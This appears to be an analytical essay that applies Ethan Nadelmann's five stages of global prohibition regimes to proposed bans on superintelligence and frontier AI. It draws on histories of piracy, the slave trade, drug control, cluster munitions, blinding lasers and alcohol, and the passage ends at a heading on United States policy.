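# Nadelmann's five stages of global prohibition regimes and where frontier AI stands

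## What is a global prohibition regime, and what are its five stages?

A global prohibition regime is the set of norms, treaties, criminal laws and policing that most states use to jointly suppress an activity. Piracy, slavery and drug trafficking are the standard cases. Governments once tolerated or sponsored all three, but nearly all now criminalize them and expect other governments to help stop them. The idea comes from Ethan Nadelmann's *Global prohibition regimes* (1990), in which he argued that most such regimes pass through the same four or five stages, as an accepted practice becomes a crime that persists only on a small scale.

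Nadelmann began his 1990 article in the journal *International Organization* by complaining that scholars had hardly studied how norms emerge and spread among states. *Nadelman* (2008), a set of reading notes that copies out the article's main passages and misspells its author's name, lists incest, cannibalism and human sacrifice among the acts considered illegitimate nearly everywhere. Nadelmann asked why particular norms grow into worldwide regimes of criminal law, and why some of those regimes suppress their target far better than others. Besides the three standard cases, he looked at counterfeiting, aircraft hijacking and the killing of endangered animals.

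A global prohibition regime, in Nadelmann's sense, prohibits an activity under both international law and the criminal law of individual states, and it covers private persons as well as governments. A disarmament treaty that binds only governments would not qualify, nor would laws against burglary, which every country enforces at home with little need for help from others.

Sixteen years later, Nadelmann returned to the subject with Peter Andreas, a political scientist at Brown University. In *Policing the Globe*, Andreas and Nadelmann (2006) placed the prohibitions within a longer history of how police work came to cross borders. They argued that international policing grew largely because generations of Western powers exported their own definitions of crime, partly for political and economic gain and partly to spread their morals. They disputed the view that it grew because international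 crime grew. Smith, reviewing the book in the newsletter Drug War Chronicle (*Book Review*), objected that this view takes for granted what counts as a crime, although drug trafficking, money laundering and the smuggling of migrants were not crimes a century earlier.

### Norms, regimes and moral entrepreneurs

A norm is a shared standard of proper behaviour for a given kind of actor, here mostly states and firms. For example, a state should not send its police to seize a suspect on another state's soil. A breach causes outrage even where no court could punish it.

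In *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change*, Finnemore and Sikkink (1998) argued that people who promote a norm often calculate how to change other people's preferences and identities. They called this "strategic social construction" and rejected the split between norms and governments' pursuit of their interests. When the aim is a ban, the people or groups doing this are moral entrepreneurs, who try to persuade others that an accepted activity is wrong and that states should outlaw it.

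In the study of international relations, a regime is the set of norms, rules and procedures by which states handle a shared matter, whether or not a single organization runs it. A prohibition regime aims to suppress an activity, while other regimes aim to keep one orderly. Friedrichs, in *International drug prohibition*, observed that people in many times and places have felt uneasy about narcotics, but that vague disapproval does not by itself lead to coercion. For that, states need a formal regime that specifies which substances it covers and which conduct it bans, such as trafficking or consumption. A ban on some kind of AI would likewise have to specify which systems it covers and which acts involving them it bans.

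Criminalization means making an activity an offence that a state can prosecute. Regulation sets rules for how people carry out an activity, and licensing limits who may do it. Aaronson and Shaffer (2020), in *Defining Crimes in a Global Age*, treat criminalization as a process that never quite finishes and that includes the everyday decisions of police and prosecutors as well as the text of statutes. On that view, passing a ban that nobody enforces only partly criminalizes the activity.

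### The five stages

Nadelmann based his stages on history. According to the passage that *Nadelman* quotes, most global prohibition regimes show "a common evolutionary pattern consisting of four or five stages". A stage ends when the description of the next one begins to fit.

In stage one, most societies accept the activity as "entirely legitimate under certain conditions", and for some groups of people but not others. States are often its "principal protagonists and abettors". In privateering, the classic example, a captain with a government commission could lawfully seize an enemy merchant ship, while a captain who did the same without a commission was a pirate. An activity can therefore have many rules (licences, taxes, safety codes, limits on who may do it and to whom) and still belong to stage one, because such rules presuppose that there is a proper way of doing it. The stage ends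 when critics object to the activity itself rather than to abuses of it.

In the second stage, international legal scholars, religious groups and other moral entrepreneurs redefine the activity "as a problem and as an evil". Open government involvement also gradually becomes unacceptable, a process called delegitimation. It is well advanced once a minister can no longer publicly sponsor or fund the activity without having to make excuses for it.

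The two halves of stage two can happen far apart in time. Critics may persuade clergy and legal scholars while governments go on funding the activity, in which case it has entered stage two without completing it. Petitions, sermons and scholarly articles show that people have begun to redefine an activity, whereas budgets, contracts and official speeches show whether governments still feel free to take part. Nadelmann's wording sets a fairly modest bar for the second half because it concerns only "explicit" involvement, and a government that continues in secret has already conceded something to the norm by hiding what it does.

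Stage three is the campaign for a worldwide ban. Proponents of the regime "agitate actively for the suppression and criminalization of the activity by all states" and for international conventions to that end. Calls for an industry to behave more safely do not meet this description, and neither does a national bill whose sponsors have no interest in other countries' laws. The moral entrepreneurs of stage two usually supply the first campaigners. Powerful governments may join them and then do much of the campaigning, as the United States did over drugs. Besides treaties, promoters of a norm can use other instruments to spread a duty to criminalize, including the UN declarations, model laws, legislative guides and indicators that Aaronson and Shaffer list.

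A campaign counts as stage three even if it has achieved nothing, and it may go on for generations or die out. The wording also leaves the order of stages two and three open. In the stages as written, governments lose their freedom to take part in the activity before agitation for a universal ban begins. In practice, campaigners can call for a treaty while governments still engage in the activity openly, in which case the early part of stage three overlaps with an unfinished stage two.

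Stage four begins if "the efforts of the regime proponents prove successful", as Nadelmann puts it. Legislatures outlaw the activity and police pursue it "throughout much of the world", while states set up treaties and international bodies to coordinate enforcement. The actors are now officials, including legislators, police, prosecutors, customs officers and the secretariats of international bodies. One country's criminal statute is therefore not enough, however severe the penalties, and neither is a treaty that its parties have not written into domestic law. Stage four can also last indefinitely without achieving what its founders hoped. Smith reports that Andreas and Nadelmann expected global drug prohibition to persist despite its failures, because it keeps a "symbolic allure" as a way of expressing moral disapproval.

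A regime reaches the fifth stage only "in some cases". The activity becomes much less common, persisting only on a small scale and in obscure places, and the police are left with residual enforcement against what remains. In Nadelmann's account, whether a regime gets this far depends on its members' commitment and the money they spend, but also on how vulnerable the activity is to enforcement, which technology can increase or reduce. He writes of "four or five" stages because for some activities the fourth stage is the last.

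Nadelmann based the five stages on prohibitions that became global, or nearly so. Campaigns that faded out are mostly missing from his sample, so the scheme can't be used to estimate how likely an activity now at stage two or three is to advance further. Progress through the stages can also reverse. According to Smith's review, Andreas and Nadelmann already saw the international consensus on marijuana crumbling in 2006.

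### Dominant states and moral conviction

Nadelmann accepted the realist view that the most powerful states usually get regimes that suit their own economic and political interests. He added a second, moral driver that is separate from those interests. It includes religious belief, humanitarian sentiment, compassion and conscience, but also paternalism, fear, prejudice and "the compulsion to proselytize". The term "moral" does not imply approval here, since a ban based on panic has a moral driver just as much as one based on sympathy for the victims.

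In the article's abstract, Nadelmann gives a slightly different pair of main reasons for forming a regime. He again cites moral and emotional factors, but the second reason is that one state, or two working together, cannot adequately enforce the law against crimes that cross borders. He doesn't mention dominant states there. The two versions fit together fairly well, because a state that has outlawed an activity at home and then sees offenders operate from next door acquires an interest in its neighbour's criminal code, and a powerful state can act on that interest. Nadelmann also observes that the norms that grow into global prohibition regimes typically mirror the criminal laws of the states that have dominated global society and target activities that cross borders.

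Superintelligence would easily meet the condition about borders. *Keep the Future Human* (2023), an argument for stopping short of the most powerful kinds of AI, treats prohibited development as largely an international matter because a developer can generally avoid a local ban by moving. *From Slaves to Synths?* (2026), a study of AI and legal personality, warns that prohibition alone seldom stops a technology from spreading and may drive it underground or offshore. Nadelmann would have seen this problem as a reason to form a regime. The other typical feature, that a global ban mirrors the criminal law of a dominant state, is harder to meet because a dominant state would first need to have such a law.

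Aaronson and Shaffer compare prohibition regime theory with the other main explanations for the spread of criminal prohibitions. Functionalists see common criminal laws as a natural response to the illicit markets that globalization has enlarged. World polity theorists think states copy one another's laws because their beliefs about what is legitimate have converged. They can point to legal definitions of rape, which widened across the world as ideas of individual dignity spread. Prohibition regime theory differs from both in stressing unequal power, above all that of the United States.

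Aaronson and Shaffer share that interest in power but make two criticisms of work on prohibition regimes. First, it focuses on visible signs of participation, such as treaty membership, and neglects how differently countries put the same treaty into practice. Second, it treats each state as a single actor, when policy comes out of struggles among agencies, professions and interest groups inside it. Both criticisms seem fair, and both matter when using the stages to interpret current events. Counting signatures will tend to overstate how far a prohibition has come, and attributing a single view to the United States may hide disagreement among its legislature, defence ministry and president.

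### Frontier AI and superintelligence

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, so the systems it covers change with every major release. Superintelligence means AI that would far exceed humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, a fixed threshold that doesn't change as AI improves.

Writers on the subject do not keep to these meanings. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), a draft treaty with commentary, lists artificial general intelligence (AGI), human-level machine intelligence, artificial superintelligence and superhuman machine intelligence as names that people use for AI that outperforms human reasoning. *Keep the Future Human* distinguishes AGI from superintelligence and proposes blocking both. Legal drafts add definitions of their own. It is therefore necessary to check what someone who wants to ban "AGI" means by the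 term before treating their position as evidence about superintelligence.

The development of frontier AI and the building of superintelligence need separate places on Nadelmann's scale, because a person or a government can consistently accept one and condemn the other. The Statement on Superintelligence, which some 68,000 people had signed by late 2025 according to *From Slaves to Synths?*, calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that the work "will be done safely and controllably" and strong public buy-in. Signatories can still use, sell or improve the AI systems now on the market without contradicting that demand. The signatures are therefore not evidence that the public has come to see frontier AI as an evil, nor does governments' enthusiasm for current AI show that they would welcome superintelligence.

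Law can draw the same line. The drug conventions outlaw the heroin trade but leave morphine lawful in hospitals. The closest example for AI is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), another draft treaty. Its first article bars parties from developing or deploying artificial superintelligence (ASI), or seeking to. Under the same article, some AI capabilities and infrastructure "staying far from ASI" may be acceptable if they are under international supervision and only parties to the agreement operate them. The result would be a prohibition regime for superintelligence and a strict licensing regime for much of the rest of AI.

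The line between superintelligence and ordinary frontier AI is not clean. Nobody knows how much further progress would produce superintelligence, so the draft forbids parties to engage in or permit activities that "materially advance toward ASI". Read strictly, that clause could prohibit the next large training run at any leading company. *Keep the Future Human* notes that the only known way to make powerful and general AI is through massive computations in deep neural networks, so an attempt at superintelligence would probably begin with the same chips, data centres and staff as an ordinary frontier model. The compute cap in the 2023 draft would also directly affect frontier development, whatever the developer's aim. A ban on superintelligence can leave most existing AI and most of its uses lawful, but how much frontier development it would allow depends on where the drafters put the boundary.

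The stages are awkward to apply to superintelligence because it does not exist yet, whereas piracy and the slave trade existed long before anyone tried to stop them. A regime would therefore have to suppress attempts to build it, that is, the research, training and investment aimed at such a system. The draft agreement's phrase "seek to develop" covers these attempts. On that reading, the test for stage one is whether governments and the public accept such attempts as a legitimate business, and stage five would mean that almost nobody is still trying. A regime might also be able to tolerate far fewer remaining attempts than with smuggling or piracy, since a single success could defeat the purpose of the ban.

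The Statement's ban is a moratorium, meaning that it would end when stated conditions are met, while most of the regimes Nadelmann studied were meant to be permanent. Superintelligence probably still fits his scale, because the stages depend on whether states treat an activity as a crime and act together against it, and a moratorium with criminal penalties would meet that description while it lasted. The difference may well change the politics, though, because a government can support a moratorium on work it considers premature without agreeing that the work is evil. It could therefore reach stage four with the moral half of stage two incomplete. No published work appears to place AI on Nadelmann's scale, so such judgements are inferences from his criteria, not his findings.

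## Did earlier prohibitions follow the stages in order?

Earlier prohibitions followed the stages only roughly in order. Piracy, the slave trade and drug trafficking all began as businesses that governments ran, sponsored or protected, and all ended up as crimes under national law and treaty, but the steps between overlapped or came out of sequence. Governments agreed to abolish privateering without much of a moral campaign, and Britain twice went to war with China while China was trying to keep opium out. The table compares dated events from the three histories with Nadelmann's stages.

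| Stage | Piracy and privateering | Slave trade | Drug trafficking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Accepted practice | Governments commission privateers in wartime; the United States last does so in the War of 1812 | Britain wins the contract to supply slaves to Spanish America, 1713 | European colonies in Asia run opium monopolies; Britain and China fight two opium wars between 1839 and 1860 |
| 2. Redefinition as an evil, and governments' withdrawal | Parties to the Peace of Westphalia renounce privateering, 1648, but the practice continues | Campaigners found an abolition society in London, 1787; Britain bans the trade for its own subjects, 1807 | Christian groups campaign against the opium trade in the late nineteenth century |
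| 3. Campaign for a worldwide ban | Britain lobbies other powers to accept the Paris Declaration, 1856 | Britain obtains a declaration against the trade at Vienna, 1815, and search treaties from 1817 | The United States convenes the Shanghai conference, 1909; the Hague convention follows, 1912 |
| 4. Criminal laws and treaties in force | English piracy statute, 1536; Paris Declaration, 1856; High Seas Convention, 1958 | British felony law, 1811; Brussels Act, 1890; Slavery Convention, 1926 | Single Convention, 1961; convention against trafficking, 1988 |
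| 5. Small remainder | Privateering gone by 1900; piracy persists in a few waters | The Atlantic trade ends in the 1860s | Not reached |

### Piracy and privateering

Robbery at sea was a capital crime in England long before the Crown stopped sponsoring it. Parliament tightened the law on trying pirates in 1536, but English and later British governments kept commissioning privateers until the end of the Napoleonic Wars. Stage four's criminal law and stage one's open state sponsorship therefore overlapped for almost three centuries.

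Governments seem to have given up privateers mainly because they needed them less. *Piracy, State-Formation, and the Bounding of Social Systems* summarizes the sociologist Charles Tilly's account, in which cities and states at first supported piracy. By the later eighteenth century, European monarchs had permanent armed forces far larger than any others in their territories, and a king with a standing navy has less use for hired raiders. The article criticizes Tilly for treating piracy as the opposite of legitimate state action, since the word "pirate" itself reflects states' efforts to discredit the people it describes. Neither account gives preachers or legal scholars much of a role.

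Moral entrepreneurs are also hard to find in the treaty history. The Peace Palace Library, a law library in The Hague, dates the first renunciation of privateering to the Peace of Westphalia in 1648, but that bound only the signatories, and privateers were still sailing two centuries later. The Declaration of Paris abolished privateering internationally on 16 April 1856. *'That Moral League of Nations against the United States'* explains the declaration as a package deal in which Britain accepted wider rights for neutral shipping in return for an end to privateering, which the United States was relying on in case of war with Britain. Most of the world's ports were then closed to privateers, which the article credits with ending the practice. It also calls the declaration the first multilateral treaty open to all powers and meant to create universal law. If so, this kind of treaty, which became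 the main legal instrument of later prohibition campaigns, began as a bargain over naval advantage.

The United States, Spain, Mexico and Venezuela stayed out. The naval historian Crawford notes that the United States had commissioned no privateers since the War of 1812, even though it refused to give up the right by treaty. During the Civil War, Congress authorized the president to commission them, but he never did, although the Confederacy used them. The American government finally renounced privateering during its war with Spain in 1898. Closed ports may well have mattered, because privateers needed somewhere to sell captured goods, but navies had also outgrown the practice, and the two explanations are hard to separate. In either case, privateering went from stage one to stage four with little of the moral redefinition that Nadelmann puts between them.

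States suppressed piracy proper before they codified its definition in a general convention in 1958, when pirates had long been rare in most waters. An activity at stage five still needs policing, because it can return. Somali crews hijacked dozens of merchant ships a year around 2010, until naval patrols and armed guards made hijacking too risky.

### The slave trade

The slave trade follows the stages more closely, as expected, since Nadelmann based his scheme partly on it. In 1713 the British government was pleased to win the contract to supply slaves to Spain's American colonies. Over the following decades, Quakers and other Protestants turned opinion against the trade, founded a national abolition society in 1787 and sent Parliament hundreds of petitions. The Act of 1807 barred British subjects from the trade, at first punishing violations with fines and forfeiture. Parliament made slave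 trading a felony in 1811, after it became clear that merchants could absorb the fines.

Britain then tried to get other countries to stop. At the Congress of Vienna in 1815, eight powers declared the trade repugnant to humanity but set no date for ending it. From 1817 Britain negotiated treaties that let its warships search suspected slavers under other flags and bring them before courts with judges from both countries. Britain paid Spain £400,000 to agree. Britain used force where money and argument failed. Brazil had banned the trade in 1831 but hadn't enforced the ban. In 1850 British warships seized slave ships inside Brazilian harbours, and within months Brazil passed a new ban and enforced it. The United States allowed British officers to search its ships only from 1862, and the Atlantic trade collapsed soon afterwards. Roughly a quarter of all the enslaved Africans taken across the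 Atlantic made the crossing after 1807.

Britain outlawed the slave trade at home before it began campaigning for a worldwide ban, so part of stage four came before stage three. This fits Nadelmann's remark that global prohibitions copy the criminal law of dominant states, since a law must exist before it can be copied. One country's statute can therefore be an early sign of a campaign as well as a late result of one.

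The British also outlawed the slave trade a generation before they outlawed slavery itself. Campaigners targeted the trade partly because Parliament was more likely to agree to ban it. Slavery remained legal in most British colonies until the 1830s, in the United States until 1865 and in Brazil until 1888. Anyone placing "slavery" on the scale in 1820 would have had to say whether they meant the trade or the institution. This is a precedent for criminalizing one part of a business while the rest stays lawful.

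### Drug trafficking

The first national opium bans recorded in *The Historical Foundations of the Narcotic Drug Control Regime* (Buxton, 2008), an institutional history written for the World Bank, were Chinese. Emperors prohibited opium in 1729 and again in 1799 because its use offended Confucian morality. British merchants smuggled it in from India, whose opium exports rose from 127 tonnes in 1800 to 6,372 tonnes in 1857. When Chinese officials drove the smugglers off, the British government sent its navy to defend them, and the settlements that ended the two opium wars forced China to legalize the trade.

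China thus had both a moral objection and a criminal law about 180 years before the first international conference on the subject, but it lacked the power to make other countries care. Colonial governments, meanwhile, had come to depend on opium revenue. According to Buxton, the Dutch ran 1,065 opium shops in Java, which covered 15 per cent of the cost of administration, and opium covered 53 per cent in British Malaya.

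Christian campaigners in Britain and India had opposed the opium trade for more than thirty years by the time the United States took up the cause. According to Buxton, Americans came to it late because they worried more about alcohol and had almost no colonies involved in the opium business. This also made it easy for their government to take a radical position, since a complete ban would cost Americans little and other countries a great deal. When the United States convened a conference in Shanghai in 1909, world opium production was at an all-time high of about 41,600 tonnes a year, and several of the participating governments were still selling the drug. The campaign for a worldwide ban therefore began well before governments had lost their freedom to take part in the trade.

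Nadelmann's fourth stage combines treaties, international bodies and criminal law. For drugs, these arrived decades apart. The Hague convention of 1912 mostly called on governments to control production and trade and to limit morphine, heroin and cocaine to medical use. General duties to punish offenders came later, mainly in the Single Convention of 1961 and the trafficking convention of 1988, which also covers money laundering. *The stages of the international drug control system* (2005) instead divides this history into three cumulative stages. Officials first tried to limit supply by monitoring trade, from mid-century they also tried to reduce demand by treating or punishing users, and in the 1980s they added measures against trafficking itself. It rates the demand stage the least successful. This history suggests that a regime can regulate an activity through international institutions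 for half a century before it becomes a full prohibition.

Membership became nearly universal. Buxton reports that by 2005, 180 states had joined the 1961 convention and 170 had joined the 1988 convention. In the early 2000s, the sociologist Levine wrote in *The Independent Review* that every country in the world criminalized the production and sale of cannabis, cocaine and opiates outside medicine. That is no longer true of cannabis, which Uruguay legalized in 2013 and Canada in 2018. None of the three drugs is close to stage five, so this regime has been stuck at stage four for decades.

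### Cluster munitions

Nadelmann could draw on all three of these histories when he wrote, so they can't really test his model. The later ban on cluster munitions is a better test. These are bombs, shells or rockets that open in the air and scatter smaller bomblets over a wide area. Many bomblets fail to explode and lie on the ground like landmines, sometimes for decades. In *Banning Evil*, the political scientist Denise Garcia (2012) applied each stage of the model in turn to the treaty against them.

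Her first stage lasts until the mid-2000s. Major armies held the weapons in bulk, and the 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), under which governments negotiate limits on particular arms, had no specific rules on them. The redefinition began when Norwegians elected a government in 2005 that came to favour a ban and Belgium passed a national one in March 2006. That summer, Israel fired as many as four million bomblets into Lebanon during its war with Hezbollah, and up to a million failed to explode. *Banning Evil* describes the war as the shock that prompted both the Norwegian and the Belgian decisions, which cannot be right for Belgium, because its law came first. Garcia also points to campaigning by Belgian NGOs, especially Handicap International, and to Belgium's earlier decision to outlaw landmines, which it was the first country to do. This explanation fits the dates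 better.

The campaign for a treaty took less than two years. In November 2006, talks within the CCW failed, and Norway invited willing governments to negotiate outside it. Forty-six came to Oslo in February 2007, and all but Japan, Poland and Romania agreed to conclude a ban by the end of 2008. After further meetings in Lima, Vienna and Wellington, 107 states adopted the text in Dublin in May 2008. Ninety-four signed it that December, and it came into force in August 2010.

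Norway gained this speed by going ahead without the main producers. The CCW talks included all of them, and they were in no hurry. Countries in the Oslo Process could ignore their objections, but the United States, Russia, China, Israel, Pakistan and Brazil then stayed out of the treaty. Norway itself gave up cluster munitions that made up 40 per cent of its arsenal, and Britain signed despite having used them often. NATO allies generally worried more about the legal trouble of fighting beside American forces that kept the weapons than about losing their own.

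*Banning Evil* concedes that the criminal-law element of Nadelmann's theory is "perhaps still absent" here. This slightly understates the role of criminal law, because the convention obliges its members to impose penal sanctions on people under their jurisdiction who break its rules. However, the usual offender is an army acting on its government's orders, which police will not arrest, so the regime has the treaties and statutes of stage four but hardly any of the policing.

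Garcia also thought the treaty had created a code of conduct that reached well beyond its members. She considered it "highly unlikely" that a country aspiring to "the moral high ground of politics" would use these weapons again.

So far, she has been right about the treaty's members. Human Rights Watch's *Cluster Munitions* (2026) reports no confirmed use by any state party since 2008. Human Rights Watch helped found the coalition that campaigned for the treaty and has an interest in its success, but it also has reason to publicize any violation. By 2023, members had destroyed 99 per cent of their stocks, nearly 1.5 million munitions, according to Human Rights Watch (2023).

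For non-members, the forecast failed almost at once. Syrian government forces began using cluster munitions in 2012, the year her article appeared. Combatants in eastern Ukraine used them in 2014 and 2015, and a Saudi-led coalition did so in Yemen from 2015. American practice fitted her expectation better for a while. The United States had nearly stopped using the weapons, and it produced and transferred none for several years after 2016, which some observers read as a quiet alignment with the treaty. In July 2023 it began sending them to Ukraine, and in 2026 both the United States and Türkiye disclosed plans for more transfers. Between mid-2025 and mid-2026, Iran, Myanmar, Russia, Thailand and Ukraine all used them. The National's *Wars in Ukraine and Middle East fuel casualties from cluster munitions* (2026) adds allegations against Israel, Pakistan and possibly the United States that the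 coalition's monitors could not confirm. It also reports that Israel has a three-year production contract with the United States, although Israel announced in 2020 that its last known manufacturer had stopped. The weapons killed or injured at least 1,063 people in 2025, the third-highest annual toll since the coalition began recording, according to Reuters' *Cluster bomb casualties near record, driven by war in Ukraine*. At least 927 of those casualties were in Ukraine, so the total mostly reflects that war rather than how restrained governments are in general.

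Ukraine and the United States plainly aspire to the moral high ground, so the forecast can't be defended by saying that none of these users does. A prediction that excludes every violator by definition is also of little use.

Lawyers disagree about whether a treaty's rules bind non-members. The U.S. Institute of Peace argued in 2023 that a treaty's entry into force establishes a customary norm that also applies to non-signatories. Elvira Rosert, a political scientist, told the Völkerrechtsblog, a blog on international law, that the legal case is unambiguous when only non-parties are involved, because the convention's prohibitions don't apply to them. Rosert's position is stronger, because customary law needs general practice that states accept as binding, and a treaty's entry into force doesn't supply that when the largest military powers reject the rule in both their statements and their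 actions.

A weaker kind of influence may survive in how governments justify what they do. Finnemore and Sikkink look for a norm in those justifications as well as in governments' actions. They point out that the United States felt obliged to explain why it kept landmines in Korea, which it would not have done if nobody objected to them. President Biden called the cluster munition transfers a "difficult decision", and Ukraine's military says it uses the weapons within humanitarian law. Russia, by contrast, says that they are lawful and that the harm comes from improper use, which is how governments defend an activity still in stage one.

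Harris (2023), a political scientist, feared that the norm against cluster munitions might never recover from the American transfers, because treaty members would hear so many experts call the weapons essential. He was answering Charli Carpenter, who expected the transfers to damage the reputations of the countries involved, not the norm. Neither prediction looks entirely right so far. In March 2025 Lithuania became the first member to leave the treaty, and no other had followed by September 2026. The treaty had 112 parties then, the same number as in September 2023, because Vanuatu's accession offset Lithuania's exit. VietnamPlus' *Vientiane Action Plan on cluster munitions adopted* reports that 74 parties attended the September 2026 review conference, where Timor-Leste declared its intention to join.

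Garcia's article gave better grounds for expecting Lithuania's departure than the stages did. She had noted that Finland withdrew its support for the convention out of fear of Russia, and that Russia's refusal to sign made its neighbours reluctant.

### Blinding lasers and alcohol

In October 1995, governments adopted a fourth protocol to the CCW, which bans the use and transfer of laser weapons specifically designed to cause permanent blindness to the naked eye. No army had widely fielded such weapons, but prototypes existed and a Chinese manufacturer was already offering one for export. The International Committee of the Red Cross had argued for several years that deliberately blinding soldiers was abhorrent. The United States, which had its own programmes, came to support a ban shortly before the final negotiations. The protocol took effect in 1998, and the weapons have never been used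 on a large scale.

Blinding lasers hardly went through Nadelmann's first stage, in which a practice is settled. Campaigners had no industry to dismantle and few officers whose careers depended on the weapon. The ban was also narrow. Armies kept laser rangefinders, target designators and devices that dazzle temporarily, and the ban doesn't cover blindness that results incidentally from their legitimate use. The weapon may never have been very useful, so the protocol probably shouldn't get all the credit. The protocol also doesn't require governments to make anything a crime, so it is closer to a disarmament rule than to a global prohibition regime. Still, it shows that governments can agree to forgo something before they rely on it, which matters for superintelligence because nobody has built it yet. With blinding lasers, however, governments knew fairly exactly what they were forgoing and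 could keep nearly all related laser technology.

Alcohol is the opposite case. It was a vast and ancient business, and campaigners attacked it for a century without achieving a worldwide ban. Physicians, ministers and large employers began the American temperance movement in the early nineteenth century, and by the mid-1830s it had a mass following that overlapped with the movements against slavery and for women's rights. Several countries then tried prohibition, including Finland from 1919 to 1932 and the United States from 1920 to 1933. American campaigners founded a World League Against Alcoholism in 1919 to spread the ban abroad, which fits stage three. Treaties of 1890 and 1919 restricted the sale of spirits in much of colonial Africa, but governments went no further, and most of the national bans collapsed.

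Finnemore and Sikkink attribute the failure to the content of the norm. Drawing on Margaret Keck and Sikkink's own earlier work, they hypothesize that campaigns spread well across cultures when they concern legal equality or bodily harm to vulnerable or innocent people, especially if a short causal chain links the act to the injury. Slavery and women's suffrage met these criteria, but drinking mostly didn't. They add that norms against drinking and smoking grew stronger once people learned about fetal alcohol syndrome and secondhand smoke. This explanation is plausible but a bit too neat, because temperance speakers also talked constantly about harm to innocent people, such as beaten wives and hungry children.

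A simpler explanation for the lack of a global ban on alcohol is that people of every class drank in the countries that wrote the treaties, and several of those countries depended partly on income from wine, beer or spirits. Buxton describes recreational opium use as limited to elites and bohemians in most places, with China and South East Asia as the major exception. In the 1920s the United States had strict laws against both alcohol and narcotics, but only the narcotics laws spread, which is hard to explain if the strongest state simply exports its criminal code.

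### A rival account with a tipping point

Finnemore and Sikkink divide the life of a norm into three stages. In the first, emergence, norm entrepreneurs try to persuade governments, usually working through an organization such as the Red Cross. In the second, the cascade, governments that have adopted the norm press others to follow, and the others do so for legitimacy, conformity and self-esteem. In the third, internalization, people take the norm for granted, which is why hardly anyone now debates whether women should vote.

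Finnemore and Sikkink concluded from the studies available in 1998 that a norm rarely reaches the tipping point between emergence and cascade before a third of the world's states have adopted it. Women's suffrage is their best-documented case. It took from 1848, when American campaigners met at Seneca Falls, until 1930 for twenty states to grant women the vote, and none did so without strong domestic pressure. Some forty-eight more followed in the next twenty years, including countries with little or no domestic movement. Support for the landmine ban grew much faster, from about sixty states, again roughly a third, in May 1997 to 124 that December.

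It matters which states adopt the norm, as well as what proportion do. Finnemore and Sikkink call a state critical if the norm's purpose would suffer without that state's support. A country that neither made nor used landmines could not be critical to the landmine norm. France and Britain were producers, and their decision in mid-1997 to back the treaty probably helped set off the cascade. The norm cascaded without the United States, so not every critical state has to agree.

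This adds a way to measure progress in the middle of a campaign, which Nadelmann's scheme lacks. Stage three has no internal milestones, so it includes both a petition backed by five governments and a treaty one signature short of entering into force. Finnemore and Sikkink also explain why the pace should change. An observer should look for domestic movements before the tipping point, and for governments that join because their peers have after it.

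Cluster munitions show why both halves of the criterion are needed. The Oslo Process passed a third of today's 193 UN members, about 65 states, within fifteen months of its first meeting. Under the life cycle, many more adoptions should have followed. Instead, the total rose only from 107 states in 2008 to 112 parties and 12 signatories by 2026, or about 64 per cent of UN members if signatories are counted. Nearly all the willing states joined at the start. The states whose absence most weakens the ban, above all the three biggest producers, never joined. Their absence would have suggested that adoption would level off, even though the number of early adopters pointed to a cascade.

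The life cycle was meant to cover norms in general, so it leaves out most of what makes a prohibition regime distinctive, including criminal statutes, extradition and police. It ends when a belief has become automatic, whereas Nadelmann's scheme ends when an activity has become rare. The first can happen without the second. Nearly every government accepts that heroin trafficking is a crime, but heroin remains easy to buy.

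### What the stages can and cannot tell us

One objection is that Nadelmann drew his pattern from prohibitions that succeeded. His choice of cases partly answers this, because he also looked at mixed results. According to the reading notes in *Nadelman*, he examined prostitution and the killing of whales and elephants alongside piracy and slavery. But even his weaker cases had attracted some international action, and campaigns that were ignored left no regime to study. A proper test would list all attempts at a worldwide ban, including the forgotten ones, and count how many passed each stage. The alcohol case suggests that the numbers would be low.

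The stages also describe more than they predict. They do not specify when a campaign will succeed, only that stage four begins if it does. Nadelmann makes some causal claims elsewhere, chiefly that a regime's success depends on how vulnerable the activity is to policing, but these concern the last step and do little to explain how a campaign gets from stage three to stage four. Finnemore and Sikkink likewise admit that scholars have no theory of why norms tip and cannot specify in advance where or when they will. Their threshold of a third is a regularity drawn from a handful of cases. The stages are still useful for identifying where an activity stands and what kind of event would count as movement. Garcia's article illustrates the difference, since her account of how the treaty came about holds up much better than her forecast.

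The objection about power is the most serious of the three, because it concerns what drives the process. *The global drug prohibition regime* concludes that drug prohibition resulted from a series of political decisions by a specific group of powerful states at the centre of the world economy. On this view, the moral campaign was only a detail of how those states presented their policy. The histories above give this view plenty of support. Britain traded away belligerent rights to undermine an American strategy, and it sent warships into Brazilian harbours to end the slave trade, having earlier used them in Chinese waters to protect the opium trade.

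Nadelmann did allow for coercion. As *Banning Evil* summarizes his later book with Andreas, the methods of stage three range from diplomatic pressure to military intervention. But the stages still put persuasion before power, and for opium the order was closer to the reverse, because China's objections changed nothing until a strong state adopted them.

However, norms don't always need the backing of powerful states to spread. New Zealand, Australia and Finland were the first countries to give women the vote, and Finnemore and Sikkink note that Britain and the United States followed ten to twenty years later. Small and middling states also wrote the bans on landmines and cluster munitions over American opposition. Nor is power enough to make a norm spread, as the failure of alcohol prohibition abroad shows.

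How much power a campaign needs probably depends on whether a country gains anything by acting alone. Women in New Zealand could vote whether or not Frenchwomen could, and Norway spared civilians from its cluster bombs by renouncing them, even though Russia kept its own. But a single developer in a country outside the agreement could defeat a ban on superintelligence. Britain faced a milder version of this problem after 1807, when its merchants had left the slave trade but Brazil's ports were still open to it.

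## Do governments still treat frontier AI development as legitimate?

Governments still treat frontier AI development as legitimate. The United States, China, the European Union and the United Kingdom all promote it publicly and support it with money, contracts or computing power. None of them appears to have ever disowned the pursuit of superintelligence, although British and American leaders sounded more worried in November 2026 than a few months earlier. Frontier AI development is therefore still in stage one by Nadelmann's criteria. Superintelligence is harder to judge because governments seldom discuss it separately from the rest of AI.

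### The United States

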